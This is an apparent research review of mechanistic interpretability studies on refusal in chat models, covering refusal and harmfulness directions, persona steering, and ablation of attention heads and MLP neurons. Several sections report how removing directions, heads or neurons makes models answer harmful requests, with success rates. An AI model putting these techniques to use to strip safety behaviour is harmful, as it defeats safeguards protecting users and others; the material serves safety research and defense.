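Harmful prompts and refusals usually occur together, so a direction computed from harmful and harmless prompts could represent either harmfulness or refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by comparing activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the closing part of the chat template.

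The useful cases are the model's mistakes, where it accepts a harmful instruction or refuses a harmless one. At the last instruction token, the activations for these cases grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, but at the end of the prompt they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. Zhao and colleagues point out that if the model had misjudged these instructions, the second grouping could reflect harmfulness as well.

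To get causal evidence, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. The cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless instructions, so the refusal rate alone could not distinguish them. The researchers therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers.

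When asked whether a request to make a cake could cause harm, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". When asked the same question about a request to make a bomb, the model answered "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed this to "No", and so did adding the refusal direction. The refusal direction probably doesn't represent danger, because adding it made the model deny that a bomb could cause harm. It more likely promotes words such as "No" and "Sorry" whatever the question.

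That interpretation weakens the cake example, because a push towards "No" could hide a change in the model's judgement. It also leaves unclear what the direction controls. A reader of Zhao and colleagues' online summary objected that answering "No" is not refusing to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may directly elicit refusal words, and that whether models represent the broader idea of declining to answer remains an interesting question. They expected mixed behaviour, with some real refusals, if the prompt did not prescribe the two answers.

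The harmfulness signal can survive when refusal fails. Zhao and colleagues used it to classify harmful requests phrased as persuasion that Qwen2 had failed to refuse. It identified 75% of them, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) report that harmfulness also remains readable from the activations in some languages where the model does not refuse. The fine-tuning method *HARC* (2026) is meant to close this gap by coupling the harmfulness and refusal directions.

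Readings at the last instruction token need care, however. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured a harmfulness direction at this position in 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the projections depended mainly on which token ended the instruction, so the direction could not serve as a comparison for refusal. A direction that only tracked final tokens probably would not change the model's output about a cake, so this problem casts more doubt on the clustering than on the steering result.

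Refusal and judgement may also be less separate in some models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that removing the refusal direction from a Llama model lowered its score on a test of judgement, while removing a persona direction did not. This suggests that the refusal direction in that model carries more than a tendency to say "Sorry".

### Eleven kinds of refusal

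The experiments so far treat refusal as one behaviour with one cause, harm. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and other non-compliance, in one model each from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Six kinds involve safety, content policy or professional advice, and the other five involve missing abilities, unclear requests or over-refusal.

In Gemma, most pairs of directions had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety and content policy resembled one another more than they resembled those for missing abilities or unclear requests.

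Joad and colleagues then steered the models on 200 prompts, half of which the models should refuse and half of which they should answer. They had chosen the prompts so that each model, without steering, refused 50% of each half. In Gemma, adding any of the 11 directions raised both refusal rates above 90%. The other two models mostly behaved the same way, except when the direction for incomplete requests was added. It raised the rates only to 65% and 70% in Llama, and left them at 50% and 47% in Qwen.

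The similar final figures are weaker evidence than they look, because steering this strong pushes most rates close to the maximum. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts also rose together at lower strengths, which is more informative, although the directions for non-safety refusals needed slightly more steering to produce the same effect. But the directions produced different wording. One made the model stress that it is not human, another led to short expressions of confusion, and those from safety datasets led to talk of illegality or harm.

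Ablation showed much larger differences. The table gives the share of previously refused prompts that each model no longer refused after Joad and colleagues removed a direction. The test pool covered all kinds of refusal.

| Direction removed | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Hate speech | 6.5% | 19.1% | 0.4% |
| Unsupported requests | 0.9% | 14.5% | 3.1% |
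| Over-refusal | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| Mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Only the direction computed from a mixture of kinds of refusal stopped most refusals in all three models. In Qwen, the over-refusal direction also stopped most refusals, and a second safety direction, from a different dataset, stopped 59.5%. Joad and colleagues write that removing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse while 30–50% of the non-safety kinds remained, which is hard to reconcile with the low figures in the first row.

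A simple model explains how differences between refusal directions can show up under ablation but not under steering. Suppose each kind of refusal adds equal amounts of a shared direction s and a direction of its own, all perpendicular to one another. Any two of the 11 refusal directions then have a cosine of 0.5, much as in the data. Steering along any of them adds some s, and steering harder makes up for the partial match with s. Ablation has no adjustable strength, and removing one kind's direction from a prompt of another kind removes only half of the reading along s, which may leave enough for a refusal. Removing the average of all 11 directions removes the whole reading. The two exceptions in Qwen would fit this model if those directions contained more of s than the others.

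Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders for Gemma and Llama to look for such a shared part. For each kind of refusal, they selected the ten features whose frequency increased most between harmless prompts the model answered and harmful ones it refused. A small core of features recurred across kinds, while many others appeared in only one or a few and matched a particular style or subject, such as legal disclaimers. Vectors rebuilt from the top features had average cosines of about 0.85 to 0.97 with the original directions. Adding the selected features also caused refusals, while adding random features had a much weaker effect.

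In Llama, the feature results are less uniform. The features for help with crimes raised refusals of harmless prompts from 50% to 98%, but refusals of harmful prompts only to 59%. Some of the shared features also received labels about harm in one dataset and about the model's abilities in another. These features may represent refusal in general or have several unrelated meanings.

### A persona that suppresses refusal

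A direction can also affect refusal without being a refusal direction. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) used system prompts to tell two models to be compliant or the opposite, and took the difference between the average activations as a compliant-persona direction. They added this direction while the models responded to 313 harmful prompts. In some runs they also added the refusal direction, and in others they removed the persona direction again. The table gives the refusal rates.

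| Intervention | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona added, refusal added early | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Persona added, refusal added at one late layer | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Persona added, refusal added at two late layers | 65.5% | 70.0% |
| Persona added, then removed at the same layer | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Persona added, then removed slightly later | 85.9% | 75.7% |
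| Persona added, then removed later still | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Persona added, random direction removed | 1.6% | 32.3% |

When Llama's refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, the model complied with only 42.2% of the prompts, and the other 56.2% of its outputs were incoherent or otherwise degenerate. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes refusal and that the persona prevents it from being expressed in the late layers. They think this explains why adding the refusal direction late helps, though only partly in Llama, while adding it early does not.

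The experiments support this conclusion less firmly than the near-perfect recovery to 96.8% suggests. In that run, Zhong and Li removed the persona direction at the layer where they had just added it, which mostly undoes the addition. The removals at later layers are more informative, and suggest that the effect of the addition stays mainly along the persona direction for a short distance, then changes other parts of the activations in ways that removing the direction no longer reverses.

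The failure of early refusal steering is also ambiguous. In Llama, 95.8% of the answers in that condition counted as compliance, yet they contained almost no harmful information, with an average leakage score of 0.01 compared with 0.61 for the persona alone. The early addition evidently changed the answers in a way the refusal rate does not capture, and Zhong and Li acknowledge that it may introduce a separate failure.

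Another possibility is that the persona push simply cancels part of the refusal signal. Zhong and Li reject this explanation because the two directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. But a push of strength s lowers the projection on the refusal direction by 0.18s in Llama and 0.28s in Qwen, which could matter if s is large. Measuring the projection during the steered runs would settle the question. If the projection stayed high while refusal disappeared, the strict direction account would be wrong for these runs.

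Other work also finds that persona and refusal interact, though not always in the same way. *Who's asking?* (2024) found that changing the kind of user the model seemed to be talking to affected refusal more than attempts to steer refusal directly. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) measured the direction that a role-play framing adds. In Llama 3.1 8B, that direction had a cosine of +0.65 with the refusal direction, whereas the cosine for Zhong and Li's persona direction was slightly negative in the same model. "Persona" evidently covers several directions, depending on the prompts used to compute them.

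In Falcon-Mamba, a model without attention, the cosine was −0.30. When refusal alone was strengthened, the model still complied with 38.0% of harmful role-play requests. Removing the persona direction as well lowered compliance to 17.5%, so at least in this model, the refusal direction did not capture everything that determined whether the model complied.

### Control and normal use

In each of these studies, changing a quantity in the activations changed the refusal rate, so at least one such quantity controls refusal. Ablation also gives some evidence that the model uses this quantity in ordinary runs. Harmless prompts have projections onto r near zero, so removing r gives a harmful prompt a value that is common in ordinary runs. Strong steering gives weaker evidence because it may produce activations that no ordinary prompt would.

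Even so, the direction researchers remove may not be the one later components read. In the two-dimensional example, removing b₁ stops refusal even though the model reads w. A direction can also come from a model that has not yet learned to behave as an assistant. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* found that directions from late in pretraining steered the finished chat model modestly in the expected way, though directions from after chat training were much more effective.

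The experiments also don't show where the model computes refusal. In *Refusal is redundantly distributed not localized*, an informal replication on Llama 3.1 8B, removing each layer's own difference in means worked equally well whether or not it included the layer that had supplied the best single direction. A layer can therefore provide an effective direction without being necessary. Finding the heads or neurons that write the direction requires intervening on those components.

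## What happens when attention heads are removed or patched

### Patching heads into a harmless request

The 2023 experiments in *Refusal mechanisms* used 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests for instructions on making an object, such as a bomb or a pie. The experimenters patched the residual stream of Llama-2-7b-chat from harmful runs into harmless ones, one layer and token position at a time.

Some of the effects were unsurprising. Early in the network, patching at the object's position made the model process the request as if it were about a bomb instead of a pie. Late in the network, patching at the last position copied over the finished output signal. But patching also had a strong effect at a chat-template token between the request and the answer, which has nothing to do with the object. Patching there made the model refuse while still identifying the request correctly. It declined to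 explain how to make "a pie or any other harmful or illegal item".

Attention heads produced most of this signal. The experimenters patched heads one at a time and kept the six with the largest effects. With all six patched, the model offered to help with the pie but warned that it could not give a recipe with illegal ingredients. It refused outright only when the experimenters also amplified the heads' outputs, and then it also refused to help with quilts, poems and teddy bears.

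In reply to a reader's question, the experimenters reported two further tests on a harmful prompt. In one they ablated the six heads, and in the other they replaced the heads' outputs with those from a harmless prompt. The model refused strongly both times, so the heads were not necessary for refusal.

The average difference between a head's outputs on harmful and harmless prompts was similar for all six heads. Subtracting the mean of these differences, a single direction, from the residual stream suppressed refusal better than intervening on the heads did. The two results are compatible, since the subtraction can also remove what other components added to the stream.

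The experiments did not identify the other components. They covered one model and one type of request, and the write-up gives sample answers instead of refusal rates. In preliminary tests with other prompt templates, four refusal heads appeared every time.

### Scoring heads by what changes without them

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, wanted to test all 1,024 heads of the same Llama-2 model. They estimated that generating full answers with each head disabled in turn would take about 850 GPU hours. Their Safety Head ImPortant Score, or Ships, needs only the probabilities of the next token. For a harmful query q and a head h, it is

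Ships(q, h) = D_KL( p(q) ‖ p₋ₕ(q) )

where p is the model's normal distribution over next tokens, p₋ₕ is the distribution with the head disabled, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart.

The divergence measures how far the distribution moved, but not in which direction. Zhou and colleagues argue that a safety-trained model begins its refusals in much the same way every time, so a large change probably leads away from refusal. It could also lead to nonsense, so they generated full answers for the highest-scoring heads. Disabling the top head for each query raised the average share of harmful queries that succeeded from 4% to 64% in Llama-2-7b-chat, and from 27% to 55% in Vicuna-7b.

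Their second method, Sahara, looks for a group of heads that matters across a set of harmful queries. It collects the last-layer activations for all the queries and extracts their main directions by singular value decomposition. It then scores each head by disabling it and summing the angles between the original directions and the new ones. Sahara starts with the highest-scoring head, then repeatedly adds the head that shifts the directions most when disabled along with those already chosen.

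Such a large effect from a single head is hard to reconcile with the 2023 result, in which the same model kept refusing without six of its heads. Much of the difference probably comes from how the heads were disabled. Zhou and colleagues used two methods, flattening and shrinking. Flattening forces the head to attend equally to every token so far, so it still outputs an average over the prompt. Shrinking leaves the attention pattern alone and scales the head's output almost to zero. The table gives the rise in successful harmful queries on one test collection, with the heads chosen separately for each method.

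| Heads disabled | Attention flattened | Output shrunk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +63 points | +1 point |
| 3 | +72 points | +2 points |
| 5 | +66 points | +3 points |

Shrinking is closer to ordinary ablation, and its effect agrees with the 2023 result. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the heads matter because they pick out the harmful information in the prompt, and that redundancy may hide the importance of some of them. Alternatively, later components may work without a head's output but fail when that output is misleading. The two methods selected mostly different heads, which complicates the comparison. Shrinking also had a larger effect, averaging 22 to 30 points, when Zhou and colleagues chose the heads separately for each query.

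Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b shared many of their ten highest-scoring heads. When Zhou and colleagues replaced all of the aligned model's attention weights with the base model's, the model remained almost as safe. They infer that pretraining largely determines what these heads contribute to safety. But both chat models were fine-tuned from Llama-2-7b, so they started with identical heads. The overlap suggests that fine-tuning preserved the heads' roles, but it is little evidence about unrelated models.

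Later work has not settled on a small number of heads. *ASGuard* (2025) ran Sahara on Llama 3.1 8B and found safety heads in both early and late layers. *First Token Matters* (2026) ranked heads by another method and kept 200 in each of two models, about a fifth to a quarter of each model's heads. That number was a chosen cutoff, not an estimate of how many heads refusal needs.

### Ranking heads by the refusal direction

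Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, ranked heads by how much they write along the refusal direction. Their method already mixes the two accounts, because it uses a direction to choose components. If o is a head's output at the last token of a harmful prompt, its score is

s = |o·r| / ‖r‖

Because of the absolute value, a head that writes strongly against refusal scores as high as one that writes strongly for it, although removing the first head should make the model refuse more. The score also leaves out harmless prompts, so a head that wrote the same large amount along r on every prompt would rank highly without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

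For each of 50 harmful prompts, Huang and colleagues removed the top-ranked heads from four Llama and Qwen chat models and used a guard model to judge the answers. Removing a moderate number of heads made harmful answers much more common, while removing around 200 made the text too short or incoherent to score. Removing many heads from Qwen-7B-Chat also produced a new kind of answer, an apology followed by a statement that the model was not sure what the user meant. These made up 4% of answers with 100 heads removed and 46% with 200. A keyword scorer could easily count them as refusals, but Huang and colleagues attribute them to uncertainty or incoherence.

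In Llama-2, certain heads ranked near the top for all 50 prompts. Most of the top heads were in the middle and upper layers, whereas Huang and colleagues describe the heads selected by Sahara as mainly early. Both lists could be right, since an early head can change what later heads write without writing much of r itself. There is also some evidence that heads chosen for their alignment with a refusal direction support it. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that, in three models, removing the five heads most aligned with a shared refusal direction lowered the projection on it more than removing random heads did.

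### Spreading safety over more heads

If refusal depends on a few heads, an adversarial prompt only has to disturb those heads. Huang and colleagues found that such prompts lowered the combined score of the top eight heads, so they tried to make models less dependent on any small group of heads. They used a variant of dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that the rest learn to work without them.

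They first collected each model's own responses to 256 harmful instructions and to a set of ordinary ones, then fine-tuned the model to reproduce both. On the harmful instructions, the training switched off each head in every layer with a probability of one half and doubled the outputs of the remaining heads, which keeps the expected total the same. On the ordinary instructions, all heads stayed on. The quantity to minimise was

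0.2 × (error on harmful instructions, heads dropped) + 0.8 × (error on ordinary instructions, all heads on)

Training a model to reproduce refusals under dropout should spread the signal across heads, because the model then fails to refuse less often. Suppose it refuses when the signal is at least 0.8, as in the earlier worked example. If a single head supplies 3.0, dropout makes the signal 6.0 half the time and zero the other half, so the model fails to refuse on half of the training steps. If ten heads supply 0.3 each, every head that stays on contributes 0.6, and the signal falls below 0.8 only when at most one head is on, which happens about 1% of the time.

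After this training, the rate of harmful answers rose much more slowly as Huang and colleagues removed heads. The models also gave far fewer harmful answers to adversarial prompts. The table gives the range of harmful-answer rates across four kinds of adversarial prompt, the refusal rate on harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

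| Model | Harmful answers, before → after | Over-refusal, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 38–100% → 0–0.7% | 79.1% → 81.1% | 46.4 → 45.6 |
| Llama-3 | 74–100% → 0–1.3% | 62.6% → 60.2% | 65.0 → 63.8 |
| Qwen | 81–100% → 0–2% | 54.3% → 54.2% | 54.2 → 53.2 |
| Qwen-2 | 75–100% → 0.7–21% | 14.5% → 13.3% | 69.9 → 70.0 |

These comparisons are with the original models, so they combine the effect of dropping heads with that of extra training on refusals, which might have helped by itself. Huang and colleagues report that lower dropout rates could lead to overfitting and a notable loss of general ability, so the high rate seems to have helped prevent at least those problems. They could not tell whether the small declines on some general tests came from dropout or from the limited set of ordinary instructions.

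Harmful answers increased more slowly as heads were removed, which is more direct evidence that the signal had spread. The same result could occur if later components had learned to refuse at a weaker signal, but the model should then also refuse more harmless requests. Over-refusal rose only in Llama-2, by two percentage points, so spreading is the more likely explanation.

The trained models still refuse, but removing the same number of heads no longer has the same effect. The component account's short list of essential heads may therefore result from how developers trained a model rather than from anything refusal requires.

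### Heads that suppress refusal

Some heads work against refusal. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, some of which often answer harmful requests. They trained a linear probe to predict refusal from the activations at the final token, then applied it to every token of the reasoning. In the less safe models, the probe's refusal score rose, levelled off, and dropped sharply at the last few tokens, the fixed template text that closes the reasoning. Safer models showed little or no drop.

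The probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and normal answers to ordinary ones, so its high score during the reasoning might mean only that the model had detected the harm. The late drop still needs explaining, because the template text is the same for every prompt but the score dropped only on harmful ones.

Yin, Leong and colleagues looked for the cause of the drop in the attention heads, the only components that carry information between positions. They passed each head's output at the drop through the probe separately. Apart from a constant, the resulting score is the head's projection on the probe's weight vector, so here too the researchers used a direction to choose components. A small fraction of heads, scattered across the deeper layers, had strongly negative scores.

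Without intervention, two of the models gave harmful answers to between 19% and 38% of prompts. Scaling down 3% of the heads brought the share of harmful answers below 10%. This makes it more likely that the heads suppress refusal rather than merely correlate with its absence. But scaling down too many heads could make the output collapse, and Yin, Leong and colleagues also name superposition and self-repair as limits of the method.

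They therefore used the drop to choose training data instead. For each of 40,000 safety examples, they measured how far the refusal score dropped between the plateau and the end of the reasoning. Fine-tuning on the 700 examples with the largest drops reduced harmful answers in the two models to between 3% and 6%, compared with between 1% and 2.5% for all 40,000. The smaller set also reduced accuracy slightly less on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

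Some heads suppress refusal, which makes it harder to count how many heads refusal needs. If a researcher removes one head that adds 1.0 to the refusal signal and another that subtracts 1.0, the total does not change, even though both heads affect it.

### Why removing heads can change so little

*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) and *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) report that removing single heads, or groups of heads within one layer, barely changed refusal in several newer models. Yin, Han and Li, however, found that suppressing a few heads was enough to stop refusal in Llama-2 and Llama-3, and that other heads kept writing along the refusal direction even when adversarial prompts succeeded.

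Redundancy explains at least part of the null results. Frank had people label 33 answers from Phi-4-mini for each of several interventions. The intact model refused all 33 times. It refused 32 times with the leading head removed, and 30 times with either five or seven heads removed from one layer. Removing ten heads spread across layers reduced refusals to 8. The choice of heads also mattered, since removing an older selection of 26 heads left 14 refusals.

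These samples are small, so the single-head result does not rule out a real drop of up to about 15 percentage points. The labels also recorded only whether an answer was a refusal. Some models may have more redundancy across layers than others. In Gemma-2-2B, intervening on several groups of heads at once lowered refusals only from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30, according to an automatic scorer.

A researcher may also remove the wrong heads, because the heads that start a refusal may not be the ones that write most of the refusal signal. Frank looked for heads that start refusals by comparing sensitive prompts with closely matched harmless ones. In Qwen3-8B, one head in the middle of the network attended mainly to the sensitive word on politically sensitive prompts and to punctuation on the matched prompts. Its direct contribution to the refusal tokens' scores was less than 1% of the total and ranked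 292nd among 1,152 heads.

Swapping this head's activation between the paired prompts nevertheless had the strongest combined effect among the ten heads tested. Frank measured how the swap changed the probability of the harmless prompt's normal answer, which is lower after the sensitive prompt. Putting the harmless activation into the sensitive run closed 1.13% of the gap between the two prompts, and the reverse swap produced 0.34% of it. Both effects were small, but none of 10,000 randomised comparisons matched them.

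Removing the head also lowered the contributions of five of six later heads. Frank therefore calls this head a gate, meaning a head that triggers a cascade without carrying most of the signal. The later heads attended mostly to formatting tokens and strengthened the signal the gate had started. Removing a similar gate weakened three of five later heads in Phi-4-mini and two of three in Gemma-2-2B.

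A ranking by direct contribution, such as Huang and colleagues', could miss a gate of this kind. Finding the gate is also not enough to control refusal. Removing the single head that acts as the gate in Phi-4-mini left 32 of 33 refusals in place, so other routes to refusal must exist.

### The size of an ablation

Self-repair is another candidate, but how much of it a researcher sees depends on how the ablation changes the component. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measured this with pairs of true and false statements that differ in a single fact, asking four chat models whether each statement was true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict.

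Let a be such a neuron's activation on one statement, a′ its activation on the partner statement, m the midpoint between them and Δ = a′ − a. Setting the activation to some value v then amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between its values on true and false statements, and −1 gives it the value it has on the opposite statement.

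Zero and mean ablation can both deliver large unintended doses. If a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner, the midpoint is 4 and Δ is −2, so setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −4. This pushes the model towards "false" far harder than the false statement would, when the researcher only meant to remove the neuron's information. If the neuron's average over the whole dataset is 4, replacing its activation with that average gives a dose of 0, as intended. But for another pair with activations of 4.6 and 4.4, the same replacement gives a dose of −5.

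Ahmad and colleagues then varied the dose and measured the contribution E of components further along the network. Between doses of −1 and 1, it was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

If γ is negative, the component partly opposes the neuron in the normal run, and its opposition fades as the neuron's signal is reduced. For example, a component with an own contribution of 1 and a γ of −2 contributes −1 in the intact model, 1 at a dose of 0, and 3 at a dose of −1. A researcher would measure 2 units of apparent repair after removing the signal and 4 after reversing it, although only the size of the component's input differs between the two experiments.

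Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components (neurons and other directions fixed by the model's weights). Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at doses in between, with a median error of at most 9% of each component's range. A backup that switched on only after damage would have produced a jump instead of a line. Beyond a dose of −1 the response levelled off, so the formula cannot be used to predict how much repair a very large ablation would produce.

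Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test in a well-studied GPT-2 circuit also acted as counterweights, including heads that earlier researchers had interpreted as backups. There is good evidence that much apparent self-repair occurs because heads that normally oppose an answer oppose it less, at least in tasks judged by a single token. Ahmad and colleagues did not test refusal, which involves generating whole answers.

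Their argument still makes the head experiments harder to compare. Zhou and colleagues flattened attention or shrank outputs, Huang and colleagues set outputs to zero, and the 2023 experimenters both ablated heads and swapped in outputs from harmless prompts. Each method gives a different dose, which can also vary from prompt to prompt. But an uncontrolled dose cannot fully explain the 2023 null result, because swapping in the output from a matched harmless prompt is a dose of −1, and Llama-2 still refused.

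The remaining explanations are redundant heads, counterweights or both. Weakening the targeted heads in steps while measuring the others would help distinguish them. Redundant heads that work independently would keep contributing the same amount, counterweights would contribute steadily more, and a true backup would contribute little until the signal fell below some level.

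## What happens when neurons are switched off

A layer contains a few dozen attention heads but thousands of MLP neurons, so neurons allow a more detailed version of the component account. As with heads, researchers usually rank neurons by a measure that takes little compute, then intervene on the highest-ranked ones.

### Copying activations from a safety-trained model

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, ranked neurons by comparing each model before and after safety training. They trained base models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma families to follow instructions, then to prefer harmless answers. The training added only a learned scaling factor for each MLP activation, so every neuron kept the same reading and writing vectors.

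They ran both versions on the same text, an answer the earlier version had written, and compared each neuron's activations token by token. The neuron's change score is

score = √(average of (a_before − a_after)²)

Ordinary activation patching changes the prediction of one token, but judging whether an answer is safe requires the whole answer. Chen and colleagues therefore patched for every token of the answer. They ran the safety-trained version on the prompt and the answer so far, and saved the activations of the top-ranked neurons. They then ran the earlier version on the same text with those activations swapped in, added the resulting token to the answer, and repeated the process.

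Patching 20,000 neurons, between 2.9% and 5.7% of the total, brought the earlier version to over 90% of the trained version's safety score. Patching the same number of random neurons in each layer had no effect. A separate model produced the score by rating how harmful each answer was, with lower numbers meaning safer answers, so the score doesn't measure how often a model refused. Comparing the scores directly also makes the recovery look slightly more complete than it was. Gemma's score went from −8.2 to −12.6, against −13.6 for the trained version, which is 93% of the trained version's score but only 81% of the improvement from safety training. On HarmBench, another collection of harmful prompts, the three models recovered between 71% and 82% of the improvement.

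This tests sufficiency, so it doesn't show whether the trained version would become unsafe without these neurons. The training method could change only MLP activations, so the difference between the versions had to start in MLP neurons. The informative result is that a small share of them was enough. Chen and colleagues note that developers often adjust all of a model's weights, with unknown effects on safety neurons.

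The researchers also trained versions of the models to prefer helpful answers, and found about 15,000 neurons that ranked highly for both helpfulness and safety. Copying these neurons' activations from the helpful Llama 2 into the safe one raised the safe model's harm score by 9.7, and copying the safe model's activations into the helpful one lowered the helpful model's score by 12.9. The same neurons can support either behaviour depending on how active they are, so a description of safety neurons needs to include their activations as well as which neurons they are.

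### A thousandth of the neurons

Herring and colleagues needed only one version of each model. They ran 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts and recorded every MLP neuron's activation at the last token. They computed the difference between each neuron's mean activation on the harmful prompts and on the harmless ones, and kept the 0.1% of neurons with the largest differences, positive or negative. They excluded neurons that were among the most active on at least 80% of a varied set of prompts. They tested the selected neurons by setting their activations to zero while the model answered 100 new harmful requests.

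A second experiment, meant for comparison with steering, used neurons chosen with a smaller set of prompts. The table gives the refusal rates before and after switching off the neurons in each experiment.

| Model | Larger selection set | Smaller selection set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90% → 34% | 43% → 20% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84% → 47% | 58% → 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% → 34% | 89% → 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86% → 18% | 73% → 12% |
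| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 93% → 12% | 97% → 26% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 90% → 58% | 93% → 34% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87% → 2% | 83% → 13% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 78% → 8% | 66% → 5% |

Switching off the neurons greatly reduces refusal in most models, but the size of the effect varies. In the main experiment, refusal nearly disappeared in Qwen 2.5 7B, while both three-billion-parameter models lost fewer than half of their refusals. Model size does not explain these differences.

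The two columns also show different refusal rates for the unmodified models. Llama 3.2 1B refused 90% of the requests in one experiment and 43% in the other. Herring and colleagues attribute the different baselines to the smaller selection set, but the choice of neurons cannot affect a model in which none have been switched off. Something else must have differed, perhaps the scoring or how the answers were generated, and this makes the rates after ablation uncertain too.

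Herring and colleagues did not switch off an equal number of random neurons for comparison, so the experiment does not show how much of the drop in refusals is specific to the selected neurons. In the main experiment, a judge model also rated how far each answer complied with the request. This score rose by an average of 31% in the Qwen models but only 6% in the Llama models, whose refusal rates had fallen by 37 to 68 percentage points. Many of the Llama answers apparently stopped counting as refusals but still gave the user little of what they had asked for.

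### The comparison with steering

Herring and colleagues argue that switching off neurons does less damage than steering with a whole activation vector (the difference in means). At the strongest setting of each method, their quality score stayed above 0.96 in all eight models with the neurons off, but ranged from 0.41 to 0.89 with steering. MMLU accuracy stayed within one point of normal with the neurons off, but fell almost to zero with steering.

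But the strongest settings are not equivalent. A neuron's activation can go no lower than zero in this experiment, so the intervention can only remove what the neurons write, whereas the experimenters can make a steering vector as strong as they choose. Herring and colleagues report that moderate steering reduced refusal by a comparable amount, and that quality fell sharply only with stronger steering. A fairer test would adjust both methods until they reduced refusal equally, then compare the damage. It could also include ablation of the refusal direction, which hardly changed general-knowledge scores in Arditi and colleagues' experiments.

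The quality score is another weakness. It is one minus the share of repeated word sequences, so a fluent answer about the wrong subject would score close to 1. The MMLU result is better evidence that switching off the neurons left the models' other abilities intact, but it does not show that this does less damage to them than equally effective steering.

In discussing earlier work, Herring and colleagues also state that the refusal direction decomposes into fewer than 0.1% of MLP neurons, but they did not measure this. They selected neurons by activation alone, so their list could include neurons that write almost nothing along r and omit others that write a lot. Testing the claim would require adding up the selected neurons' projections on r and comparing the sum with the total.

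### Choosing the neurons

If a few neurons carry refusal, different searches should find roughly the same ones. Chen and colleagues repeated their training with five random seeds, and the lists of neurons overlapped by more than 95%. *NeST* (2026), which selects neurons with probes, reports that lists from two collections of harmful prompts overlapped by more than 90% in most models.

Li, Su and colleagues (2026) found much less agreement in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* They used another method to select neurons in four models, once for each of ten collections of harmful prompts. The neurons selected for all ten collections made up between 48% and 62% of those selected for at least one.

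Part of this gap arises because the shared fraction shrinks as more lists are compared. Suppose every list has 100 neurons, of which 95 are common to all lists and five are unique to each. Two lists then share 95 of 105 neurons, or 90%, but ten lists share 95 of 145, or 66%. More seriously, the overlap fell to between 0.14 and 0.19 after Li, Su and colleagues removed neurons that the same method had selected for ordinary instructions. Much of the original overlap evidently consisted of neurons used to understand and answer any request.

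Agreement between lists is also poor evidence that the neurons matter. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways of ranking the rows of a model's weight matrices, where each row computes one output number. Most of the rows that mattered for refusal feed directly into MLP neurons, and setting such a row to zero silences its neuron. But the rankings also covered attention and other parts of the MLP, so a row is not always a neuron in the sense used so far.

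The researchers first tested general language ability. They removed the 30% of rows ranked lowest and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. A good ranking should put dispensable rows at the bottom. In Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity rose to 98 when the ranking used integrated gradients, a method that estimates each row's effect on the output from gradients, and to about 140,000 when it used average activation. Although average activation was worse at identifying dispensable rows, its rankings were more stable. Its rankings from 8 and from 128 text samples had a correlation of 0.994, against 0.965 for integrated gradients.

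In the second test, Eswar and colleagues checked whether the rankings could find rows that affect refusal. They scored each row by its effect on the difference between the logits of refusal and compliance openings, and compared harmful prompts with matched harmless ones. They then removed the rows that most favoured compliance with harmful requests to see whether the model would refuse more. Llama 3.1 8B originally refused 2.4% to 48.8% of harmful prompts, depending on the subject. For hate and crime, removing the selected rows raised the rate to 82–95%, while the model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts.

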